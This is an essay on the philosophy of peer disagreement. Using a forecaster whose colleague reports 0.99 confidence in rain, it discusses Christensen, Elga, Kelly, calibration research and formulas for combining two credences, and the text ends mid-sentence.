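# How to Respond to a Peer Who Reports Excessive Confidence

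## The problem of a peer who is almost certain

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy concerned with what a person should believe after learning that someone equally well placed to judge disagrees. In the standard cases, two people are about equally confident in conflicting answers. In other cases, one is certain, or almost certain, and the other can't see what would justify that confidence.

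Suppose you are a weather forecaster. You and a colleague have equally good records, and this afternoon you both went through the same station reports, satellite images and model runs for tomorrow. You put the probability of rain at 0.40, and your colleague puts it at 0.99. Your colleague isn't joking, and neither of you is ill or short of sleep. What should you now believe about the chance of rain?

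Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, used a less extreme version of this case, in which the two meteorologists arrive at 55% and 45%. Christensen finds it obvious that each should move toward the other, unless one of them has some special reason to claim an advantage. This is easy to accept, partly because the adjustment makes so little difference. Neither moves more than ten points if they end up anywhere between their starting figures. You and your colleague are 59 points apart. If you keep your figure, you forecast a day more likely dry than wet, and if you adopt your colleague's, you tell people that rain is almost certain.

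### Credence, odds and the rest of the vocabulary

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The *odds* are your credence in a claim divided by your credence in its denial. Your credence of 0.40 in rain gives odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, and your colleague's credence of 0.99 gives odds of 0.99/0.01, or 99.

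Odds are worth using because the credence scale makes differences near 0 and 1 look small. Credences of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 look close together, but the corresponding odds are 99, 999 and 9,999 to 1. A forecaster whose stated confidence matches the results will see one dry day in every hundred forecasts of rain at 0.99, and one in every ten thousand at 0.9999.

You can also measure how far apart two people are by dividing the higher odds by the lower. The result is about 1.5 for Christensen's meteorologists and nearly 150 for you and your colleague. If you both began the afternoon with the same view of how often it rains at this time of year, your colleague has treated the same charts as evidence for rain about 150 times as strong as you did.

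An *epistemic peer* is someone you have reason to think is as likely as you to be right about a question, before you count the disagreement itself. Christensen's example is a friend with whom you have split restaurant bills for years. You both do the sum in your heads and usually agree, and when you don't, your friend turns out to be right as often as you.

*Conciliation* means changing your credence because a peer disagrees, normally toward the peer's. Its best-known form is the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as your own. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011), which rejects the view, illustrates it with an agnostic whose credence that God exists is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1. On the equal weight view, each should move to 0.3. *Steadfastness* means keeping your credence, or nearly keeping it, after you learn that a peer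 disagrees. A juror who is 0.8 confident of guilt, hears an equally attentive juror say 0.2, and remains at 0.8 is being steadfast, whether or not that is reasonable.

The last term is *higher-order evidence*. In an interview with the website 3:16, Christensen described it as evidence that bears on a claim by bearing on how reliably you have thought about the claim. In an example from Christensen's 2007 paper, you are a doctor who has just worked out a patient's dosage, and you learn that somebody earlier gave you a drug that makes 99% of people botch this kind of task. The news has nothing to do with the patient or the medicine, but you should still lose confidence in your figure and get someone to check it, even if you are in the lucky 1% and your figure is correct.

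Disagreement with a peer can work in the same way. Christensen argues that you always knew a mistake was possible, and that an actual disagreement makes it more likely that one has occurred. The disagreement doesn't show who made the mistake.

### Two notions of a peer

Writers on disagreement mean different things by "peer", and in your case the difference affects the answer.

In the strict sense, peers are equal in the things that produce good judgement. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, took the term from Gary Gutting, who had introduced it in 1982. Kelly counts people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, put it more starkly, saying that peers share literally all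 their evidence and are equal in the abilities and dispositions they use to interpret it. They add that real people will rarely, if ever, meet this standard.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, use a looser notion, on which a peer is someone you take to have reached an opinion reasonably, from evidence and reasoning that probably differ from yours. They doubt that anyone can say clearly what it means to share the same evidence. Their example is two chicken-sexers, people who have learned to tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. Both look at the same chick, and one is 0.7 confident that it is male while the other is 0.9 confident. They have the same sensory information, but for all they know they are responding to different cues in it, so it is unclear whether they have the same evidence.

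If your colleague is a strict peer, no private radar image or phone call from the coast can explain the 0.99. The whole gap comes from how the two of you read the same evidence, so the report is purely higher-order evidence. At least one of you has probably read the evidence badly, even if, as many philosophers think, the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence. Christensen points out that this flexibility can explain a disagreement only when the two opinions are fairly close. If reasonable readings could range from 0.40 to 0.99, the data could hardly be said to support anything.

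If your colleague is a peer only in the loose sense, they may be almost certain for the innocent reason that they know something you don't. Feldman and Warfield describe a forecaster who respects a competitor, finds that they disagree about the weekend's weather, and can't tell which of them has the extra information. The competitor's 0.99 is then evidence about the weather as well as about the competitor, and a large move toward it may be right. The two notions of a peer also differ on how to combine opinions. Two separate bodies of evidence that point the same way should together count for more than either does alone, but if both people have the same evidence, it shouldn't be counted twice.

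The running case comes close to fitting the strict notion, since you both studied the same data, but it doesn't fit completely. Christensen stipulates that applying the forecasting models takes judgements of similarity as well as calculation, and such judgements raise the chicken-sexer problem again. Your colleague may have noticed that tomorrow's pressure map resembles one from six years ago, while you had the same map in front of you and didn't notice. It is not obvious whether that is a difference in evidence or in skill.

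### What near-certainty adds

In the standard cases, confidence doesn't affect the calculation because both peers are equally confident. Christensen specifies that neither diner felt more or less sure than usual about the sum. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends watching a horse race who become equally confident of different winners. You and your colleague differ in confidence, since your credence of 0.40 is barely a conviction and your colleague is almost certain. You therefore have to interpret your colleague's confidence, and there are two sensible ways to do it.

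It may be a sign of better evidence or better reasoning. People don't usually become very sure of things for no reason, and Christensen observes that somebody who is highly confident typically has good grounds for thinking that highly reliable reasoning lies behind the opinion. Near-certainty is often simply correct, too. If your friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, you should be 0.999999 confident that it lost. (Even this can give way quickly. In Christensen's version each ticket carries three numbers whose sum is the entry. You do the addition and find no match with the winning number in the paper, then your friend does it and announces a win. Your confidence should fall far below its starting point, since either of you could have slipped in the adding.)

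A peer's near-certainty may also be a sign that the peer has misjudged. Elga says that if one learns that a trusted forecaster is confident it will snow tomorrow, one should become confident too, but if the forecaster is confident it will rain eggplants, one should conclude that the forecaster is crazy. Christensen's example is a friend who is sure that she is the messiah. Milder overconfidence is more common. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023) reports that studies typically find that, of the opinions people hold with 80% confidence, perhaps 60% are true. Dorst asks when such a gap shows irrationality, but whatever its cause, the gap matters to someone deciding how far to trust a confident report.

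A colleague's forecast of 0.99 for rain is awkward to deal with because forecasters do sometimes have good reason to be that sure. The more extreme the figure, the more informative it would be if your colleague had good grounds for it, but the more reason you have to suspect that they don't. If you accept Independence, the principle that your reasons for discounting a peer must not rest on your own reasoning about the disputed claim, you also can't dismiss the forecast by arguing that the data plainly support 0.40.

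On Elga's refined version of the equal weight view, you ask how likely you would have thought yourself to be right, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed issue but considering the circumstances of the disagreement, including how confident each party was. So someone can be your peer about tomorrow's rain in general but not once you have heard their forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of peer. A likelihood peer is as likely as you to judge the question correctly. A conditional peer is someone you would think as likely as you to be right *if it turned out that you disagreed*. Before hearing a colleague's forecast, you could consistently regard them as a likelihood peer and also think that if they reported 0.99 and you reported 0.40, the error would most likely be theirs. But you need a reason to think this, and equal overall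 records don't provide one, because they may include very few forecasts as extreme as 0.99.

The direction of the confidence also matters. In the running case, you lean toward a dry day and your colleague is almost sure of a wet one. If you move far enough toward your colleague's view, your probability crosses 0.5 and your forecast reverses.

Suppose instead that your colleague had said 0.01. You both now expect a dry day, but you still have a disagreement to resolve. Your odds on rain are 66 times your colleague's, and a couple planning an outdoor wedding might well hire a tent at 0.40 and save the money at 0.01. Easwaran and colleagues argue that two opinions on the same side can support each other, so that the right credence after comparing notes is more extreme than either person's original one. They call this synergy. It makes sense when both people have something separate to contribute,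 but it looks dangerous when one of them is merely overconfident, since neither has an obvious motive to object.

The remaining possibility is that your colleague reports a credence of 1 and means it literally. The odds are then 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan excludes credences of exactly 0 and 1 partly for this sort of reason, but his better reason is that no future evidence could shake a belief held with credence 1. A forecaster who was literally certain that it would rain tomorrow would still believe it had rained after a whole day of blue sky. Mulligan thinks such a credence is wrong even in mathematics, where a proof that everyone thought was rigorous sometimes turns out to have a subtle flaw. In ordinary speech, "I'm certain" usually means something short of this, so it is worth asking your colleague which they meant.

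### How the question arose

The general worry about disagreement is old. Kelly quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held in *The Methods of Ethics* that if I have no more reason to suspect error in another mind than in my own, comparing our conflicting judgements reduces me to "a state of neutrality". In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes's rule and have common knowledge of one another's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Kelly replies that people with identical priors already agree on what any piece of evidence would show. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to two people who have read the same evidence differently, as most disagreeing peers have.

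The current debate took shape between 2005 and 2010. Kelly opened it in 2005 with a defence of steadfastness, arguing that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's strong disagreement does not in itself tend to make it irrational to go on believing as you do. Christensen and Elga both argued the other side in 2007. Feldman and Warfield's collection followed in 2010, with chapters finished two or three years earlier. In it, Kelly defended a more moderate position, that your total evidence, including peers' opinions, settles what you should believe. Feldman and Warfield remark that nobody in the volume defends the view that one can always safely ignore a peer.

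The debate mostly left open how far to move. Christensen said that a person with excellent reason to think both parties equally likely to have erred should come close to splitting the difference, but declined to offer a detailed method for other cases. This omission matters very little when the credences are 0.55 and 0.45, but a great deal when they are 0.40 and 0.99. Easwaran and colleagues addressed how far to move in 2016 with a rule for combining credences. Mulligan's earlier paper, published in 2021, criticized the existing rules for taking account of people's confidence but not their competence.

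*The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence* (Mulligan 2026, *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*) made excessive confidence a problem in its own right. Mulligan holds that the existing conciliatory rules give incorrect results when the other party is sure, or almost sure, of being right, and that a Bayesian form of conciliation does better. This description is broad enough to include your near-certainty about the lottery ticket, which is not excessive. The word fits better if we reserve it for certainty or near-certainty that a person in the peer's position could not reasonably have. We would then still need to show whether your colleague's 0.99 is excessive.

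In the meantime you have to put out a forecast, and you have four options. You can move toward your colleague, and meeting halfway would put you at 0.695. You can stay at 0.40. You can discount the report, letting it move you less than it would at face value, perhaps to 0.50. Or you can treat the report as evidence and calculate its weight from how much more often this colleague says 0.99 before wet days than before dry ones. You can do this without first deciding whether your colleague is still your peer, but you need data on their past forecasts that you may never have collected.

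## How to tell whether a peer's confidence is excessive

Independence rules out using the charts to check your colleague's 0.99. If you went back to them, saw that they support something like 0.40, and concluded that 0.99 is much too high, you would only be repeating your own forecast.

The standard wording of the principle, from Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, is that you should not rely on the reasoning behind your initial belief about a claim when you evaluate the credentials of someone else's belief about it to decide how far to change your own. Christensen wants to stop you from dismissing someone on the grounds that P is true and they deny it, so they must be wrong this time, however reliable they usually are. Someone who habitually reasoned this way could dismiss any number of experts without knowing much about their field.

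You can make the same mistake when nobody disagrees with you. In the 3:16 interview, Christensen describes a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach a farther airport, then notices that the air is thin enough to impair complex reasoning. Like the drugged doctor, the pilot can't settle the doubt by appealing to the original calculation, even if it was right.

Independence still lets you think about *how* you reached your view. Suppose you work out your share of a restaurant bill on paper, check it several times with a calculator, and get $43 each time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says $45. Christensen thinks you can stay confident of $43. Two people this careful almost never get different answers, so one of you is probably joking, lying, or not really checking. You can rule most of this out for yourself but not for your friend. This reasoning doesn't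 use the figure $43, and Christensen points out that you could have come up with it before seeing the bill.

You can therefore test any reason to distrust your colleague by asking whether you could have written it down before you looked at the charts. (Some philosophers reject Independence. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016), for instance, presents counterexamples to it and endorses a revised version.) Four things are worth checking: what the figure means, whether your colleague has evidence you lack, how their near-certain forecasts have turned out, and how predictable this kind of day is for anyone.

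### What the 0.99 means

People say "ninety-nine per cent" when they mean "pretty sure". One way to find out whether your colleague means it literally is to ask if they would risk £99 to win £1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone with a credence of 0.99 should think this about a fair bet. Someone who won't risk even £20 to win £1 probably has a credence below about 0.95, so the two of you disagree less than you thought. It's also worth checking that your colleague isn't joking. Christensen lists other reasons for announcing an answer one doesn't believe, including psychological experiments and performance art, but these are less likely in a weather office.

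A sincere and carefully chosen figure can still mean two different things. Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) distinguishes a credence "by my lights" from a credence "all things considered". The first comes from your own reading of the evidence, while the second also adjusts for what other people think. Lewis's example is someone who puts a claim at 0.8 by their own lights but at 0.6 once they have taken their peers into account.

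Lewis recommends publicly reporting your first impression, because other people can then combine it with theirs without counting anyone twice. Suppose Adam's first impression is 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie each start at 0.4. The average of the three is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already averaged her figure with Adam's and tells Charlie 0.6, Charlie will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

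Your colleague might say 0.99 but privately expect rain with a credence of 0.85, after allowing for the chance that other forecasters disagree. That colleague isn't excessively confident. Their 0.99 and your 0.40 are both estimates made before allowing for disagreement, which you can then combine. But if your colleague already knows about your 0.40, has allowed for it, and still says 0.99, either they had extraordinarily strong grounds to begin with or they gave your estimate very little weight.

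### Evidence you haven't seen

Whether a forecast is overconfident also depends on the evidence behind it. If your colleague has just phoned a ship's captain fifty miles upwind, 0.99 may be reasonable.

More often, the answer will be something like the old pressure map that your colleague thinks resembles tomorrow's. Lewis is wary of claims to special evidence because the experts may already know about it and think it too weak to mention, or it may be irrelevant. Lewis's test is to make the evidence public and see how much other people's opinions change. A large change shows that the evidence was as strong as the person who offered it believed, but if opinions hardly change, that person should give it less weight.

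You could test this by showing the old map to two forecasters who have so far put rain at 0.45. If they go up to 0.55, their odds have risen by a factor of about 1.5. Your odds and your colleague's differ by a factor of nearly 150, so the map would explain very little of the gap. If they go up to 0.95, you would have reason to wonder what you missed. Asking them is better than relying only on your own opinion of the map, because accepting the map as strong evidence would mean changing a forecast you just spent an afternoon on.

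An experienced forecaster may respond to cues that they can't describe, as chicken-sexers do, and the test doesn't work in that case because they can't show anyone the basis for their confidence. You would have to check instead whether such hunches have been right before.

### What calibration studies have found

People are calibrated when the share of their claims that prove true matches their stated confidence. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether this holds when people are very confident. They asked people to answer general-knowledge questions with two options and state the odds that each answer was right. When people put their chance of error at 1 in 100, they were wrong about 20% of the time. At 1 in 100,000 they were wrong about 15% of the time, and at 1 in a million about 5%. Participants were also willing to bet money on their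 odds, so they seem to have meant them.

Errors became rarer as stated confidence rose, so the extreme figures were somewhat informative, but they greatly overstated accuracy. If someone gives odds of a million to one and is right 19 times in 20, their record supports odds of only 19 to 1.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, separated three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating how well you did, wrongly placing yourself above other people, and being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. The first two don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy call the third kind *overprecision* and found it more persistent than the other two. A press release from the Association for Psychological Science, about experiments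 by Albert Mannes and Don Moore, gives the example of a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too quickly. If your colleague's 0.99 is excessive, it is overprecision, the only kind that matters here.

In a more recent test, Dorst recruited 200 US residents online and gave each of them 20 randomly chosen pairs from the country's 20 largest cities. They had to say which city in each pair had more people and how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence was 79.8%, but only 68.0% of their answers were right. On the pairs that most people found easy, however, they were underconfident (84.7% confident and 92.1% right). On the hard pairs, they were 75.1% confident and only 45.2% right, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random.

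Such figures come from ordinary people answering quiz questions, whereas your colleague forecasts rain for a living and finds out the next day whether it rained. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous, 1993) cites evidence that National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. The same is true of professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who also get regular feedback. If all you know is that your colleague is a working forecaster, the general research gives you little reason to call their 0.99 excessive or mark it down to 0.80.

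### When bad calibration shows bad judgement

Dorst's main argument is that even a bad record doesn't automatically show irrational overconfidence. Calibration is how well people's confidence matches the truth. Psychologists use "overconfidence" to mean being more confident than one's evidence warrants. No calibration test directly measures how much confidence the evidence warrants, so you have to infer it, and the inference depends on three conditions.

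You can infer from a peer's errors that they are overconfident only if you have no reason to distrust the opinions their evidence supports. That is, if you learned that it would be rational for them to be 80% confident of certain answers, you should be 80% confident of those answers too. This condition fails when you know something they don't. Dorst imagines a student called Georgie who is wrong about most of her geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. Her errors don't show that she reasoned badly.

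The answers must also be separate checks on the person. If I draw one coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and toss it ten times, you should be 60% confident of heads on each toss before I start. But all ten will land the same way, so you will look badly calibrated even though you did nothing wrong. Similarly, a weather front that unexpectedly stalls for four days can ruin four forecasts, but these are closer to one mistake than to four.

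Finally, the results mustn't give you a reason to expect even a rational person to be miscalibrated. Dorst thinks they often do, because researchers nearly always learn how many answers a person got right overall. That total is weak evidence about overconfidence, since sensible and overconfident people will mostly choose the same answers and differ only in how sure they are. But an unexpectedly low total is evidence that the questions were misleading or the person was unlucky, which nobody could have allowed for in advance. Dorst simulated a judge whose confidence was always exactly right. In the runs where this judge got only 60% of the answers right, average confidence was still 72.7%. A psychologist who saw one of those runs might have diagnosed overconfidence of nearly 13 percentage points.

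Whether these conditions hold can determine whether a result is evidence for or against overconfidence. Suppose someone has 50 opinions that they hold with 80% confidence. You start out thinking that the rational average confidence in them is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99, and you count the person as substantially overconfident if it is below 75%. You then learn that 70% of the opinions are true. If the conditions hold, your credence that the person is substantially overconfident should rise from 0.375 to 0.78. But if you have also learned that even rational opinions will turn out true ten percentage points less often than usual on this test, the same result should lower your credence to 0.22.

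It is unclear how much real overconfidence this explains. In Dorst's study, people's accuracy rose less steeply with their confidence than the perfect judge's did, so they weren't perfectly rational if the simulation was a fair model. Simulations came closer to the data when they included random errors of judgement or when the evidence was sometimes misleading. But Dorst realised that the misleading-evidence model suited the study only after seeing the results. He offers the study as a proof of concept.

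Your colleague's confidence can be rational and still be inaccurate. In the 3:16 interview, Christensen imagines two meteorologists who have the same data but disagree about tomorrow's rain. An Epistemology Oracle tells them that both forecasts are rational. If their records in past disagreements are equally good, each should still become less confident, because the disagreement gives each a reason to doubt their own reliability. Similarly, if the predictions your colleague makes with 0.99 confidence come true only 80% of the time because of a bad instrument they had every reason to trust, you can't fairly call their confidence excessive, but you would be unwise to take it at face value.

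### One miss and a pattern of misses

If one of the last twenty days on which your colleague gave rain a probability of 0.99 was dry, the error rate on those days was five times what 0.99 implies. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at least one dry day in twenty such forecasts about 18% of the time. Exactly one dry day in twenty is also nearly three times as likely if the true chance of rain on such days is 0.99 as it is if the chance is 0.80, so the record slightly favours 0.99 over 0.80.

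If a peer gives rain a 0.99 chance on each of twenty days and four stay dry, that result is about 5,300 times as likely if the true chance was 0.80 as it is if the true chance was 0.99. This assumes that the four misses were independent, so it helps to check the dates before saying anything. If all four fell in one week in March, the evidence is much weaker than 5,300 to 1.

An unblemished record is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecaster whose 0.99s were really worth 0.95 would still have a 36% chance of twenty wet days out of twenty. Small counts can expose gross overconfidence, but they can't tell you whether somebody deserves 0.99 or merely 0.95, which in odds is the difference between 99 and 19. (What odds on rain you should draw from such a record is a separate calculation.)

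Even if you don't know how past forecasts turned out, repeated disagreement can be evidence that a peer is unreliable. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. You are sure that yours is a good one, but a stranger's almanac contradicts it on some fact. If there are only two possible answers and the almanacs err independently, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 0.98 to about 0.60. You then look up sixteen more facts, and the two almanacs disagree on every one. Two good almanacs would almost never disagree that often, so the stranger's must be a bad one, and you can go back to trusting yours, even about the first fact.

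This reasoning respects Independence because it uses the number of disagreements without assuming that you were right about any of them. It works only if you start out more confident in your own almanac than in the stranger's. You and your colleague have equally good records, so repeated disagreements between you would show that something was wrong with at least one of you, but not which one.

### How predictable the question is for anyone

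Very few forecasts have a basis as firm as the number of tickets in a lottery. Rain tomorrow is sometimes close to certain, as when a broad front is already bringing rain to the next county, and sometimes nobody can tell.

You can therefore check how often *anyone's* near-certain forecasts come true on days of this kind. Suppose the office archive shows that when the computer models disagreed with one another the afternoon before, forecasts of 0.99 were right 85% of the time, whoever made them. You can then say that nobody can be 99% sure of this kind of forecast. That reason is compatible with Independence because it rests on other days and other people's forecasts, and you could have given it last month. Arguing that 0.99 is too high because the data support 0.40 would violate Independence, since that argument relies entirely on your own forecast.

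If you are unsure which sort of reason you have, you can imagine that you had said 0.99 and your colleague 0.40. You would still have to admit that the archive is evidence against 0.99, but you would no longer think to argue that the data support 0.40.

A ceiling on reasonable confidence also doesn't settle your disagreement. If nobody can reasonably go above 0.85, then 0.99 is excessive, but your colleague could come down to 0.85 and still disagree with you about whether to expect rain. Lewis asks people who have found a flaw in the experts, "How are you better?" The question applies to you too, because the models were as hard for you to read as they were for your colleague.

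### When the ceiling comes from the same charts

The case is harder if you more or less arrived at 0.40 from this afternoon's ten model runs, four wet and six dry. You now object that nobody could be 99% sure of rain when the runs are so divided. That general rule comes from the archive, which is fine, but you know it applies today only because of the ten runs, and you based your forecast on them too.

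Whether you may use the objection depends on what your colleague disputes. If they agree that the runs split four to six and simply feel sure of rain, you are relying on a count you both accept and a rule you could have written down last year. You don't need the step from the count to 0.40, so a third forecaster who had looked at the same runs and said 0.60 could make the same objection.

But your colleague may reply that the six dry runs all came from one model, which is always wrong when the wind is off the sea. On that view, the runs aren't really divided. Insisting that they are means taking your own side in the dispute, so it's better to drop the objection or ask someone who hasn't made a forecast how to count the runs.

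It would be worse if you had no rule before today and concluded from the charts alone that the situation was too uncertain for anybody to say 0.99. That conclusion is little more than your 0.40 in different words, although it sounds like a general remark about predictability.

Philosophers haven't settled how to word Independence for such cases, and Christensen told 3:16 that he had no formulation he was happy with. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean the particular train of thought you went through or any reasoning of that type. You could go through the runs afresh this evening and use the result on the first reading, but not on the second. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, narrows the principle differently, so that you set aside only the reasoning that the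 disagreement puts in question. This version suits the ten runs well, because your colleague's 0.99 is a reason to doubt how you interpreted them but not whether you counted them correctly.

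## Moving toward the peer, and what the usual formulas do with near-certainty

Suppose you have made all these checks and still can't tell whether your colleague's 0.99 is excessive. Your only reason to doubt it is that you disagree with it. On the conciliatory view, you should then move toward your colleague, and the hard part is deciding how far.

### Who is more likely to have made the mistake?

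The case for conciliation usually starts with a restaurant example. In Christensen's version, five people agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split the total evenly. You and a friend each do the sum in your head. You become highly confident that each person owes $43, and your friend becomes highly confident that it's $45. Since your friend has been right in about half of your past disagreements, Christensen thinks you should lose confidence in $43 and gain confidence in $45 until you find them roughly equally likely. Even opponents of conciliation typically accept something close to this.

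Christensen supports the verdict by comparing the two diners to two watches of the same make. Both are a year old and have kept good time. Yours reads 4:10 and your friend's reads 4:20. You have as much reason to suspect that yours is slow as that your friend's is fast, and it doesn't matter which of them is on your wrist.

Christensen argues that the watch comparison holds even though a watch isn't part of you and you can feel the force of your own reasoning. Suppose two forecasters with equal records ask, before looking at the data, who is more likely to have made a mistake if one ends up at 55% and the other at 45%. Each should say that both are equally likely. When they do arrive at those figures, each has an argument that looks convincing, but they both knew beforehand that they would.

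If the forecasts are 0.40 and 0.99, "equally likely" is no longer obviously the right answer to the same question, since the 0.99 may come from better evidence or from worse judgement. The symmetry argument still rules out favouring 0.40 just because it is yours, but it doesn't show that the two forecasts are equally good.

The difficulty comes from the difference in confidence, not from high confidence on both sides. Christensen imagines two people who can "see" at a glance, with extreme but not perfect accuracy, whether an eight-digit number is prime. A number looks prime to one and not prime to the other. Christensen thinks each should become less confident, even though the answer still looks obvious to both.

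When only one of you is nearly certain, the right response depends on whether the extra confidence is a sign of greater reliability. You would have no more reason to trust your friend's watch about whether it was ten past or twenty past if it also showed hundredths of a second, but you would have a very good reason if your friend had just set it by the radio time signal. Your colleague's 0.99 could be like either case.

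### Becoming the better judge by disagreeing

Elga argues that if you could reasonably favour your own opinion over a peer's, you could also come to think yourself the better judge without any real evidence. In the horse race, you and a friend are equally good judges as far as you know, and you are equally sure of different winners. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right. You would then have some evidence that you judge races better than your friend, just because you disagreed.

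Elga finds this absurd, and it looks worse over many races. Suppose you and your friend disagree about a hundred races and nobody tells you who won. If you are 70% confident that you are right each time, you would expect to have been right in about 70. If the races were independent, you would be more than 99.99% sure that you had been right more often than your friend. You would have reached that confidence only by comparing your answers with your friend's. Elga adds that it would be no more reasonable if you really were the better judge, because the comparison couldn't show that you were.

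The same reasoning counts against giving a peer's opinion more weight than your own. Suppose you always deferred to whoever was more confident, and that was always your friend. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that your friend had been right nearly every time, based only on how confident your friend had sounded.

Elga stipulates that the friends are equally confident. Suppose instead that on each of a hundred days you give rain a probability of 0.40, your colleague gives it 0.99, and neither of you finds out whether it rained. If you stay at 0.40, you will expect about 40 of the days to have been wet, and conclude that your forecasts were right on average and your colleague's were 59 points too high. If you adopt 0.99, you will conclude that yours were 59 points too low. You will think that you were both off by the same amount, 29.5 points, only if you settle on 0.695.

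The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, gives the same answer. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. You should expect 0.40 and 0.99 to score equally well on a given day only if your own credence in rain is 0.695. So if being your peer means that you expect your colleague to score as well as you *on this occasion*, you have to meet halfway. (The choice of score matters. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, would put you at 0.82.)

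But you don't have to expect equal scores on every occasion just because your records are equal. On Elga's refined view, you go by what you would have expected in advance given the circumstances, including how confident each of you is. If this colleague has usually been right when much surer than you, you can follow the 0.99 without absurdity, because your reason comes from how past forecasts turned out. Elga's argument therefore still rules out favouring either person without an independent reason, but it supports the halfway point only if you have no such reason.

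### Three ways to combine two credences

Jehle and Fitelson (2009) complained in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* that defenders of the view had never stated an exact rule. The rule most people have in mind is linear averaging, or splitting the difference. Christensen defends something close to it with a medical case. You are 65% confident of diagnosis A and 35% confident of diagnosis B, while your colleague's figures are the reverse. If you knew that your colleague was slightly more reliable than you, you should treat the patient for B, which means moving more than halfway. It would be odd, then, not to move about halfway when you are equally reliable.

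You can also combine the odds. If p is your credence and q is your colleague's, the three rules are:

Linear averaging: new credence = (p + q) / 2

Geometric mean of odds: new odds = √(your odds × your colleague's odds)

Upco: new odds = your odds × your colleague's odds

Easwaran and colleagues defend a rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". It combines credences p and q into pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). They trace the formula to an 1857 article on testimony by George Boole. They also describe a version that raises each person's odds to a power. Powers of one half produce the geometric mean, but Easwaran and colleagues don't recommend this choice because they think the power for your own odds should always be 1.

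Your odds on rain are about 0.67 and your colleague's are 99. Multiplying them gives 66, and the square root of 66 is about 8.1. To turn odds back into a credence, you divide them by themselves plus one, so Upco gives 66/67, or 0.985, and the geometric mean gives 8.1/9.1, or 0.89. Here are the results for some other reports, with your own credence fixed at 0.40:

| Your colleague's report | Linear averaging | Geometric mean of odds | Upco |
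|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.695 | 0.89 | 0.985 |
| 0.999 | 0.6995 | 0.963 | 0.9985 |
| 0.9999 | 0.69995 | 0.988 | 0.99985 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

The three rules give very different forecasts here, but the standard examples don't help us choose between them. If one person says 0.8 and the other says 0.2, all three rules give 0.5, as they do for 0.99 and 0.01. Easwaran and colleagues show that any rule gives 0.5 in such cases if it treats the two people alike and the claim and its denial alike. They think the popularity of such examples has misled philosophers into equating equal weight with averaging.

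### What averaging does with an extreme report

A report of 0.9999 implies odds about a hundred times as high as a report of 0.99, but if you average, it moves you by only an extra half a percentage point. Averaging can't take you above 0.70, whatever your colleague reports. That is too low if your colleague has been on the phone to a ship's captain upwind and has good reason to be nearly certain.

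The average is also too high if your colleague has no good reason for their confidence. Suppose they say 0.99 because their knee aches. Averaging still takes you from 0.40 to 0.695, so you now forecast rain. Averaging also moves you further when a colleague exaggerates. If they think the chance of rain is 0.70 and say so, you move 15 points, but if they say 0.99 instead, you move nearly 30.

The average, 0.695, is clearly right in one situation, when you think the data support either 0.40 or 0.99 and find these equally likely. But this assumes that your colleague's reading is as likely to be correct as yours, which an extreme report makes you doubt.

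Averaging has other problems unrelated to confidence, although an extreme report makes them worse. One is that the result depends on the order in which you meet people. Suppose a third forecaster also says 0.40. If you talk to them first, you stay at 0.40, then move to 0.695 after talking to your colleague. If you talk to your colleague first, you move to 0.695, then back to about 0.55 after talking to the third forecaster. If you average all three opinions at once, you get about 0.60. With the less extreme credences in Easwaran and colleagues' example (0.3, 0.5 and 0.8), the results range only from 0.525 to 0.6.

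The philosopher Stewart Cohen has suggested recalculating the average over everyone you have met so far. Easwaran and colleagues point out that you would then have to remember how many people had contributed to each of your opinions.

Jehle and Fitelson show that averaging also conflicts with conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. It shouldn't matter whether you and a peer learn something before or after you compromise. Suppose you both see a new satellite picture and agree that such pictures are three times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. If you have already compromised at 0.695, your odds of rain fall from 2.28 to 0.76, a probability of 0.43. If you each take the picture into account first, you go to 0.18 and your colleague to 0.97, and the average is 0.58. You would therefore forecast rain if the picture arrived before you compromised,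 but not if it arrived afterward.

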